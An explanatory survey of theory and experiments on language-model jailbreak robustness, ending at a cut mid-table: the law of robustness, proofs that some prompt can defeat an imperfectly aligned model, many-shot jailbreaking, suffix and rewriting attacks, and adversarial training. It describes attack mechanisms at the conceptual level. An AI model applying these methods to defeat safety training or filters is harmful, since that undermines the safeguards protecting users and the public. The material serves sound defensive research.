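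The law requires the inputs to satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any smooth function of them is nearly constant. Precisely, if f has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most

2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c depends on the distribution. With d = 1,000, L = 1 and c = 1, f(x) differs from its average by 0.2 or more for at most one input in about 240 million. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property once the inputs are scaled to a length of about 1, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

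The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, either +1 or −1, and the model has to fit them exactly:

1. Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. Its values cluster around their average, so it can't equal +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and −1 on another. At least one of the two values has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels occur often among the n training points, so f has to take the rare value many times. The chance that it fits all the points is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
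3. If there are N functions to choose from, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large.
4. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. A fit is therefore unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², which means that L is at least about √(nd/p).

The argument is similar when the labels are only partly random, because a model whose training error is below the noise level must correlate with the random part.

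With n = 10⁶ training points in d = 1,000 dimensions, nd is 10⁹. Ignoring constant factors, a model with a million parameters, about enough to fit the data, has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 32. The bound falls to about 3 with 100 million parameters and to 1 with a billion. If the training inputs are well separated, as random points in high dimensions are, about a billion parameters can be enough for a smooth fit, because adding up one smooth bump per training point, with the height of its label, takes n(d + 1) parameters.

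The law needs a limit on the size of the parameters because a single number with unlimited digits could encode a large set of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law, but *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the original two-layer conjecture for a standard type of network without any limit on the weights, up to a logarithmic factor. Compressing a large smooth network into a small one doesn't avoid the law, since that improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. The law doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, because it only covers networks whose training error is below that level.

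### Trying the law on a language model

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which is realistic for a large model. If each predicted token is one example, n is 15 trillion, but d has no obvious value, so the table uses three possible values.

| Choice of d | Value | Parameters for a smooth fit (nd) | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, √(nd/p) |
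|---|---|---|---|
| A low effective dimension, like the estimate of about 40 for ImageNet | 40 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 39 |
| The numbers that represent one token | 10,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 610 |
| The numbers that represent 1,000 tokens of context | 10 million | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 19,000 |

Every row would imply that the model is far too small to be smooth if the theory's premises held, but several do not. The bound also varies by a factor of 500 depending on a choice that the theory leaves open.

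Above all, the model doesn't fit its data below the noise level. Most sentences can continue in several ways, so even an ideal predictor would often be wrong about the next token. With 37 training tokens per parameter, the model may memorize some passages but can't memorize most of the text. If it sees most passages only once or a few times, its error on them stays close to its error on new text, where no predictor's error can fall below the noise level. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) describes current language models as deep in the interpolation regime, with enough capacity for near-zero training loss, but that description is hard to reconcile with pretraining on this scale.

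It is more plausible for safety training, which uses far fewer examples and may repeat them. But with a million examples and d = 10,000, nd is 10¹⁰, a fortieth of the number of parameters, and the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is only about 0.16. A model of this size could in principle fit the safety data very smoothly, so the law gives no reason to expect its refusals to be fragile.

The inputs are also discrete, so a steep slope between two tokens may be impossible to exploit. One can instead define the Lipschitz constant on the vectors that represent tokens, but von Berg and colleagues note that self-attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant in general, and a lower bound on a quantity that may be infinite is not informative. There is also no obvious reason why text should satisfy isoperimetry.

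A Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so it doesn't measure attack success even where all the premises hold. A function can fit the data while being almost flat nearly everywhere else. Doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles the constant without changing any decisions. Limiting how much the output changes per unit of input distance also gives little protection against jailbreaks, because attackers can usually change the input as much as they like.

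### A necessary condition

According to the law, small models can't fit noisy data smoothly. This doesn't imply that large models will, because the proof relies only on counting the functions a model could represent, regardless of which one training finds.

The minimum-norm regression example shows how much this matters, because it had 100 times as many weights as training examples and was still fragile. Hao and Zhang present their theorem as disproving a natural conjecture from the law of robustness, that overparameterization with benign overfitting would help robustness. The theorem doesn't contradict the law itself. A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so p equals d and the law's bound is √n. Adding features therefore doesn't allow a smoother fit. For 100 examples the bound is 10, which is also the length of the fitted weight vector in the example.

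A richer model can have p much larger than d, but even that may not guarantee a smooth fit. Von Berg and colleagues cite earlier proofs that sufficient size produces a smooth fit in one linearized model of network training, but not in a *random features* model, where the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the last layer learns.

### Extensions of the law

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. The lower bound then falls to order √(n/p), so the factor of d depends on how the data are distributed. For some data, about as many parameters as examples might be enough. They point out that models with 10 million to 100 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size that Bubeck and Sellke forecast, can robustly fit ImageNet. This is some evidence against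 the forecast, although fitting the training images robustly is easier than classifying new ones robustly.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a model of any size that fits n training examples in d dimensions below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). With enough examples, some that lie close together have conflicting noise, so a model that fits them must change sharply between them, however many parameters it has. For a million examples, n^(1/d) is about 4 if d is 10, but only 1.01 if d is 1,000.

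*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the original assumptions differently, extending the law to inputs with less concentrated distributions, mixtures of dissimilar sources, models with several outputs, and sequences in which each input depends on the one before. The last two extensions bring the law a little closer to language modelling, but they still require the model to fit the training data below the noise level.

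Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with a measure that suits classifiers better, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the decision changes. This distance doesn't depend on how the scores are scaled or on one unusually steep place. They prove that a classifier with about n parameters that fits noisy data must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance takes about nd parameters. They trained networks of increasing width to at least 99% training accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and estimated the distance by strengthening an attack until the decision changed. The distance grew with width and then levelled off, as the theory suggested. This supports the predicted direction of the effect for small image classifiers, though the fully connected networks for CIFAR-10 were only about 50% accurate on new images.

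Bubeck and Sellke had called the connection between their law and robustness on new data an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address part of it with a simple inequality. If a model has ordinary training error R and Lipschitz constant L, and the attacker can move inputs by ρ, then its error under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

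σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

If a model with Lipschitz constant L = 1 fits its training data perfectly, the noise variance is σ² = 0.25 and the attacker's budget is ρ = 0.1, then the training error under attack is at most 0.01, while the error on new data is at least 0.25 because no model can predict fresh noise. A smooth model that has memorized noise can therefore seem much more robust on its training data than it is. The paper also derives a new lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The bound has the same n^(1/d) order as before when it covers all smooth functions, but depends on the attacker's budget when it covers only functions with small error.

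### When size strengthens a misleading cue

In another setting, theory predicts that larger models are less robust. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, study a distribution shift in which a misleading cue usually agrees with the label in training. One task was to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Hair colour correlated with gender in the training data, and blond men were the rarest group. The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight during training and measured the error on whichever group did worst. This error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for the largest ones, which fitted all the training data, even though average error fell with size. In a second task, telling waterbirds from landbirds against misleading backgrounds, the lowest worst-group error was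 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data. For many other shifts, Miller and colleagues found instead that accuracy on the old and new data rises together.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result with a linear model that has a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features. The core feature reflects the true label but is noisy. The spurious feature is much less noisy but indicates the wrong label for the minority. A large model can memorize an example by adding weights that respond only to that example's noise features, just as the minimum-norm interpolator absorbs label errors. Each memorized example makes the weight vector longer.

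Suppose 100 of 10,000 training examples belong to the minority, and the core feature has the wrong sign 16% of the time. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize about 100 examples, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorize about 1,600. The minimum-norm solution therefore favours the spurious feature, even though both models fit the training data perfectly. A small model can't memorize examples. If the minority is upweighted to count for half the total, relying on the spurious feature gives a small model a weighted error of about 50%, compared with 16% for the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this in which majority examples outnumber minority ones by at least 2,000 to 1. In that setting, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, while a small one can stay below a quarter.

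Balancing the training data can reverse the effect of model size on worst-group error. When Sagawa and colleagues gave all groups equal shares in a simulation, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. Larger size also stopped increasing this error when they removed the spurious feature or made it less informative relative to the core feature. On the photographs, they discarded examples until the groups were balanced, which left 3.4% of the data, and a large network then reached a worst-group error of 15.1%. Giving the minority extra weight doesn't have this effect in the linear model, because once a model can fit every example, training leads to the same solution whatever the weights.

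The conflict with the law of robustness comes from a difference in assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke consider every function that a model could represent, and a larger model can always represent more of them, including smoother ones. Sagawa and colleagues, like Hao and Zhang, consider the particular function that a preference for small weights selects. More parameters can make a good solution available and also reduce the size of the weights that a bad one needs. The two results also concern different failures, since a classifier can be very smooth around each photograph and still predict hair colour from gender.

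In safety training, the spurious feature could be blunt wording, and the core feature could be the harm that an answer would enable. If nearly all the harmful requests in the training data are blunt, the linear model implies that a larger language model will rely more on bluntness and so be easier to fool with a disguised request. If the data contain as many disguised requests as blunt ones, the prediction reverses. The linear analysis may be a reasonable guide here, because Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear. In that regime, gradient descent finds the fit that changes the pretrained weights least. But a larger model may recognize harm more reliably before safety training begins. The core feature would then be less noisy than in the proof, so relying on it would require less memorization. The theory doesn't determine which effect is stronger, so finding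 out requires experiments that vary the size of language models.

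## Proofs that some prompt will defeat an imperfectly aligned model

Wolf and colleagues' theorem is about the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, so it doesn't have to be adapted from classifiers or regression. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for a given behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average score of the sentences it might write next, weighted by their probability, and an attacker looks for a prompt that lowers this average.

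### How a prompt shifts the odds

Before the model reads a prompt, its distribution over text is a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ the well-behaved one, and α the weight of P₋. Safety training is meant to make α small.

A prompt s then acts as evidence about which component the text comes from. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component against the good one become

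[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If a prompt is a thousand times as probable under P₋ as under P₊, it multiplies the odds by a thousand.

The theorem requires this evidence to keep accumulating. P₋ is *β-distinguishable* from P₊ if, after any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the next one adds on average more than β to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The theorem also requires the average score of P₋ to stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

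After n sentences drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio therefore averages more than βn. At least one sequence of n sentences must reach that average, so some prompt multiplies the odds by more than e^(βn). The odds become even once βn is about log(1/α). To bring the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough.

Suppose that the bad component's weight, α, is one in a million and each sentence adds one nat of evidence for that component. Since log(1,000,000) is 13.8, 14 sentences bring the odds of the bad component to about even, and 20 sentences raise them to nearly 500 to 1. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 18 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only seven sentences.

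Some other defences also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer samples n responses and shows the best one, the attack works only if all n are bad. This adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt, or about seven for a thousand responses if β is one nat per sentence. Well-behaved text in the conversation, such as the developer's instructions or the model's earlier refusals, is evidence for P₊, and the attacker needs a roughly proportional amount of bad text to cancel it.

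Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training could shorten the required prompt, because it may make the bad component rarer but also easier to tell apart from the good one. They estimated that β was about five times as large for a safety-trained Llama 2 model as for one without that training. If training reduced α from 1% to one in a million and raised β from 0.2 to 1, the length needed for even odds would fall from 23 sentences to 14.

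### Whether a real model fits the assumptions

One can always split the distribution in two, for example by dividing the sources of the training text into a bad group and a good group. The other conditions are harder to meet. P₋ has to stay bad even after a prompt that strongly encourages good behaviour, and further sentences must keep adding evidence.

Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract the components from a real model, so as stand-ins they used copies of Llama models fine-tuned on statements expressing a good or a bad trait. They also found that a simple classifier could separate the models' internal representations of good and bad statements with about 95% accuracy. This suggests that the models distinguish the two kinds of text, but a model could do that without generating text as a blend of them.

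Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem still holds, with longer prompts, even if the evidence from the kth sentence falls like 1/k^η with η below 1. How fast it falls greatly affects the prompt length needed in practice, as the following lengths show for a starting weight of one in a million.

| Evidence from the kth sentence, in nats | Sentences needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 1/√k | 58 |
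| 1/k | about 560,000 |
| 1, then half as much each time | no number is enough |

At 1/k a suitable prompt still exists, but it would be too long for almost any model to read.

### Whether training can remove the bad component

The theorem doesn't apply if α is zero. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study the common kind of training that rewards good responses but penalizes the model, with a weight λ, for moving away from the base model it started as. The best possible outcome has an exact formula:

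aligned probability of y = base probability of y × e^(r/λ) / Z

where r is the reward for the response y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A finite reward can make a response very rare but never impossible. If a harmful response has a base probability of 1% and its reward is 10λ lower than that of every other response, its probability falls to about one in two million. A smaller λ pushes it lower still, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this also increases the damage from errors in the reward.

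Their main theorem is that the largest possible gain in average reward equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences between the two models in both directions. In tests on safety and summarization, choosing the best of several samples came close to this limit, while two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short. None of these results involves an attacker. They support the premise that α stays above zero under this kind of training, but they don't establish distinguishability or how long a successful prompt must be.

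*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a different impossibility proof. It treats the network as an analytic function, which means that its values on any small patch of inputs determine its values on the whole connected region. If the ideal behaviour follows one analytic function on a patch of harmful inputs and a different one on a patch of benign inputs, no single network can match it exactly on both. But a network could come close enough on both patches for the difference not to matter. For example, the analytic function 1/(1 + e^(−10x)) is within 0.00005 of 0 whenever x is below −1 and within 0.00005 of 1 whenever x is above 1.

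### Existence and the cost of a search

A 14-sentence prompt has roughly 300 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1500 possible texts of that length, and Wolf and colleagues' main theorem guarantees only that at least one of them will defeat the model. An attacker whose guesses each work with probability q needs about 1/q guesses on average, and q can be above zero but so small that nobody ever succeeds.

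Wolf and colleagues narrow this gap with a second theorem, which shows that most texts drawn from P₋ work if they are long enough. By their estimates for one trait, about five sentences would be enough nine times out of ten. The difficulty of the attack then depends mainly on how hard it is to get something that resembles P₋. They built their stand-in by fine-tuning a model on 450 statements, which requires few resources.

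For dangerous knowledge, however, an attacker with a good copy of P₋ already has a model that gives the forbidden help. The attack is worthwhile only if a weak, badly behaved model can write prompts that make a much stronger one give that help. This seems plausible if the prompts mainly have to convey a willingness to comply, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

The theorem describes the model alone, so adding a separate output filter changes the problem. Suppose the filter misses one harmful response in a thousand, whatever the prompt. Then even a prompt that moves the model entirely to P₋ gets harmful text through only 0.1% of the time, and a longer prompt doesn't help. To do better, the attacker needs a prompt that makes the model write harmful text the filter doesn't recognize, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

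The prompts constructed in the proof work because they are around a million times more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and an input filter could use that difference to detect them. Comparing the two probabilities with Wolf and colleagues' stand-ins typically separated good statements from bad ones with over 95% accuracy. An attacker can disguise a prompt, but doing so may weaken the prompt's evidence for P₋. Filtering also has complexity-theoretic limits, and Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue for a related limit on guardrails.

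### Measured growth with prompt length

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on the safety-trained Llama 2 13B, using prompts sampled from a stand-in for P₋. The model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, close to the number they had calculated from fitted values of α and β. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The trait tested was agreeableness, so the result concerns the attitudes a model expresses and may not carry over to whether it will help with dangerous requests.

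The best-known measurements on larger models are now history. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), filled prompts with up to hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and then added a new request. With n dialogues, the average negative log-probability of a harmful response followed the curve

Cn^(−a) + K

where C sets the starting level, a the speed of the decline, and K a floor. Safety training raised C but didn't reduce a, so it delayed the attack without stopping it. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

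The mixture theory correctly predicts that longer prompts work better and that safety training only increases the length an attack needs. But if every sentence adds the same amount of evidence, it wrongly predicts that the negative log-probability falls almost linearly until the odds are about even, and exponentially after that. The shape of this curve affects how much protection safety training provides. If training doubles log(1/α) in the mixture theory, the attacker needs a prompt about twice as long, whereas if it doubles C in a power law with a = 0.5 and no floor, the attacker needs four times as many dialogues.

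Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, get a better match by assuming that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. They model the log odds after N examples as

b + cN^(1−η)

where b is the starting log odds and c the strength of the evidence. Wolf and colleagues' weakened condition leads to the same kind of growth. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They also shifted the model's internal activations towards or away from the persona.

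The probability of a matching answer rose along an S-shaped curve. The fitted model predicted how many examples would make such answers more likely than not, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the measured numbers. It made these predictions for activation shifts that the researchers had left out of the fit, so they don't test whether the curve continues beyond 128 examples. The theory gives the form of the curve, but finding b, c and η still requires measuring each model.

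Other results are hard to explain as an accumulation of evidence. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful requests, filling the prompts with up to 128,000 tokens of various kinds of text. When the prompt began with a malicious instruction, the attack success rate peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Total length mattered more than the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless text.

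If harmful examples work because they are evidence for P₋, harmless ones should work less well. Nobody has specified P₋ independently, so saying that long filler happens to be more probable under P₋ could explain any result. It seems more likely that safety behaviour, like some other abilities, becomes less reliable in very long prompts. Llama-3.1-8B did behave as the mixture theory predicts before instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Only the harmful examples made that version more vulnerable.

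*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes that the harmful examples in a many-shot jailbreak act like a small amount of fine-tuning, making the model drift away from its safety training. Its proposed defence adds one fixed demonstration of safe behaviour to the prompt. Under the mixture theory, one demonstration can offset only as much evidence as it provides, so the drift explanation would gain support if this defence works against hundreds of harmful examples.

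Success rates can also stay low when prompts are long. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) varied the length of many-shot prompts and the amount of computation that OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini used before answering. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on one set of misuse requests and up to 25% of the time on another. All these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the curves may look different for models in use at the end of 2026.

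## Experiments on model size and adversarial training

### How one example can mislead a model

Many-shot jailbreaks exploit *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Theorists study it in *linear transformers*, whose attention lacks the usual nonlinearity, because the training can then be solved by hand. The usual task is regression, where each prompt gives N example inputs xᵢ with numerical labels yᵢ, then a query x_q whose label the model must predict. One hidden linear rule generates all the labels in a prompt, and the rule changes from prompt to prompt.

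When all features are independent and vary equally, a trained one-layer linear transformer predicts

ŷ = (c/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

where xᵢ · x_q measures how closely an example resembles the query and c is a constant. A linear model that started with zero weights and took one step of gradient descent on the examples would give the same answer.

Each example adds a term to the sum, and nothing limits the size of that term. An attacker who replaces a single example can therefore make the model output any number, as Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. With 20 features and 40 examples, c is about 0.66, and a typical label has a size of about 4.5. Giving one example a label of about 140 moves the prediction by about 10. The formula has no step to detect and discard such an outlier. Ordinary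 least squares, the standard way to fit a line, has a similar weakness.

Anwar and colleagues then trained nonlinear transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on the same task. An attacker who optimized the features of one example could still bring an eight-layer model's output very close to a chosen value. An attacker who changed only labels usually had to alter several examples. The attack formulas from the linear theory made these models inaccurate but didn't produce the chosen output. The linear model therefore correctly predicted the weakness but not the attack that exploits it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear models don't learn by one step of gradient descent. Attacks designed for least squares also transferred poorly to them.

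Attacks transferred well between small transformers trained from different random starting points, but poorly between larger ones. All of these models learned the same task from the same kind of data, so shared data alone doesn't guarantee shared weaknesses, although Tsipras and colleagues' explanation of transfer might suggest that it does.

### Whether more layers help

The attacker in that proof can insert absurd examples, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) allow only correctly labeled ones in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. Their model sorts inputs into two classes and starts with some memorized knowledge of the classification rule. The attacker repeats an example that closely resembles the query but lies just across the class boundary, so its correct label is the opposite of the query's.

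Li and colleagues show that a linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent on its examples. The best step size is roughly proportional to 1/(nL), where n is the number of examples per prompt in training. With N misleading examples and d features, the error rate is at most

c₁ − c₂ (1 − a/L)^L

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and a is proportional to Nd/n, up to logarithmic factors. More misleading examples raise this bound, while more layers or longer training prompts lower it.

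In a test on GPT-2, it took two repetitions of a true but misleading sentence to change the answer of the 12-layer version, eight for the 24-layer version and eleven for the 36-layer version. The direction of this effect agrees with the theory, but the theory doesn't explain its size. The term (1 − a/L)^L is already close to its limit at 12 layers. For a = 0.5, it is 0.600 at 12 layers and 0.604 at 36. If the bound were the actual error, and ignoring the logarithmic factors, tripling the depth would let the model withstand only a few percent more misleading examples. The larger versions of GPT-2 also have wider layers, which may explain some of the difference. In their own regression experiments, Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers.

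### Adversarial training across many tasks

An attacker can also leave the examples alone and change the query. Kumano (2026) studies this case in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, using Gaussian mixtures whose orientation changes from prompt to prompt. The paper proves that after adversarial training on many such tasks, a deep enough linear transformer can approach the lowest possible robust error on a new task using only unaltered examples. Ordinary training can't achieve this even with unlimited data.

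The best robust classifier has the weights

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where μ is the average of the positive class, Σ describes how the features vary, I is the identity matrix and τ increases with the attacker's budget. Setting τ to zero gives the best ordinary classifier. Suppose one feature averages 1 with variance 1, and another averages 0.1 with variance 0.01. The two are equally informative, but the second is much easier to push across zero. The ordinary classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10 and is 92% accurate, but an attacker who can move the input by a distance of 0.51 reduces this to about 1%. For that budget τ is 1, so the weights become 0.5 and 0.1. Accuracy is then 85% without the attack and 69% with it.

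The conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore appears in a model that learns from its prompt, as it does in an ordinary classifier. Kumano also proves that, under mild conditions, robust prediction requires more examples in the prompt than ordinary prediction.

### From short suffixes to long ones

For jailbreaks, the practical question is whether adversarial training protects a model against attacks stronger than the ones it trained on. Anwar and colleagues found that training with three altered examples per prompt gave considerable protection against attacks that altered seven. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for this kind of generalization and tested it on language models.

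Their theory again uses a one-layer linear transformer that learns regression. The attacker appends M examples to the prompt and can move the features of each by a limited distance. These examples stand for the M tokens of an adversarial suffix, and the limit on distance stands for the limited vocabulary. M can differ between training and testing.

The worst-case loss was too difficult to analyse directly, so Fu and colleagues replaced it with a simpler surrogate loss that is never smaller, and solved the training exactly for that. In the solution, training on longer attacks makes the model less sensitive to every example in its prompt. Its weights shrink roughly in proportion to 1/M_train², so the squared error that an attack causes shrinks with 1/M_train⁴, while a longer attack increases it with M_test². The total error is at most of order

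d + d²/N + N² × M_test²/M_train⁴

where d is the number of features and N the number of original examples. The last term depends on the suffix lengths only through √M_test / M_train. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the developer therefore has to train on suffixes only twice as long to keep the bound the same.

This is an upper bound for a model trained on the surrogate loss, so the actual error could be much lower and follow a different curve. The bound also includes a fixed term that is four times the error of a model that always answers zero. No attack can affect such a model, so the theorem can't show whether a model has learned to resist attacks or to ignore the prompt.

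Fu and colleagues tested the formula on five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model against a gradient-based suffix search, using six suffix lengths from 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. For each model and attack method, they measured the success rate on 100 harmful requests at all 48 pairs of training and attack lengths.

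When the test used the same attack as the training, the correlation between success rate and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 on every model, including 0.76 on Llama 3 and 0.87 on Qwen2.5. Results were much less consistent for four other suffix attacks. One gave correlations of about 0.7 on Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 but zero on Llama 3. Another gave 0.58 on Qwen2.5 and 0.26 on Llama 3, which was not statistically significant. The remaining two showed little or no correlation on most models. Fu and colleagues attribute this to training having already reduced the attacks' success rates to nearly zero.

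Even the strong correlations don't show that success depends on the square root of attack length in particular. Over the 48 combinations of lengths, √M_test / M_train has a correlation of 0.96 with the plain ratio M_test / M_train and 0.83 with 1/M_train, which ignores attack length. Almost any formula in which success falls with training length and rises with attack length would probably fit fairly well. A sharper test would compare combinations with the same value of √M_test / M_train. For example, training on 5, 10 and 20 tokens and testing on 5, 20 and 80 gives 0.447 each time, so success rates should be about equal if the ratio alone determines them. Fu and colleagues plot the success rates for all 48 combinations, but their statistical test is the overall correlation, not this comparison.

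The practical conclusion, that training on short suffixes also protects against longer ones, has better support than the exponent. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting, including against 120-token suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

Suffix training protected less well against an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. It reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to around 50% on Vicuna, and from 71% to around 25% on Qwen2.5. Longer training suffixes did not lower these rates further. The formula did not predict this plateau because it has no quantity that corresponds to rewriting a request. The success rate of a second attack without a suffix, based on nested fictional scenes, fell to zero once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens.

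In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) extend the analysis to a kind of adversarial training that needs less computation because it changes the vectors that represent tokens instead of searching for adversarial text. They prove a bound on error that falls as the allowed change to these vectors grows. The bound also depends on how strongly the model's embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, stretches different directions, and it is smallest when none of the stretching is extreme. They therefore added a penalty for uneven stretching when training six language models, which gave a better balance between usefulness and resistance to six jailbreaks. A successful change to training derived from the theory is better evidence for it than a correlation that many formulas could fit.

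### Model size without and with adversarial training

Unlike these experiments, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) systematically varied the size of language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia, a family of research models from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into two-way classifiers, for example of spam or film reviews. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes a correct label to a wrong one, so no one has to judge whether an output is harmful.

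Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. A suffix attack on the film-review classifier succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. Size made no apparent difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on two tasks, but not on spam detection.

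Howe and colleagues also measured how often safety-trained Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests, and in these models robustness improved steadily with size. They suggest that larger models learn more from the same safety training.

The adversarial training results support this explanation. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models were more sample-efficient, needing fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total.

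Attackers benefited from computation too. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. When they plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, quadrupling the computation used for adversarial training would only double the computation an attacker needs. Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour, and if that trend continues, attacks could eventually require more computation than defence. This is an extrapolation well beyond the models they tested, which are small by the standards of late 2026.

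Robustness also depended on where the attacker's text appeared. The experiments tested models trained against suffixes on similar strings inserted 90% of the way through the input. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or not at all. When the string came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust.

### The theorems about size and data

The law of robustness gives only a minimum model size for a smooth fit to noisy data, so the spam and film-review results are both compatible with it. The film-review result supports the law only if the smallest models were too small for a smooth fit, and Howe and colleagues didn't measure smoothness. Because the law is compatible with both outcomes, it is of little use for predicting whether the next model will be more robust.

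The theorem that robust learning takes about √d times as many examples did better on one point, that robustness requires extra data. Models fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary examples remained easy to attack. But five rounds of adversarial training added only 1,000 attacked examples to the pool, and larger models needed fewer rounds. The theorem has no term for model size, so it couldn't have predicted the larger models' advantage, and its learner doesn't have the benefit of pretraining. Howe and colleagues didn't vary d, the number of input features, so their experiments don't test the growth with √d.

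Adversarial training reduced accuracy in some experiments, as predicted. It lowered the quality of ordinary answers in Fu and colleagues' chat models, although evaluators still rated the models about as good as or better than an older reference model. In Howe and colleagues' classifiers, accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Anwar and colleagues found a moderate loss of accuracy when they trained against altered labels and very little when they trained against altered features. The theory is right that robustness and accuracy can conflict, but whether they do depends on the task and the attack.

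### Expensive and cheap attacks

Larger models seem to gain the most robustness against attacks that need a long search. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with 200 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate within ten attempts.

| Type of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
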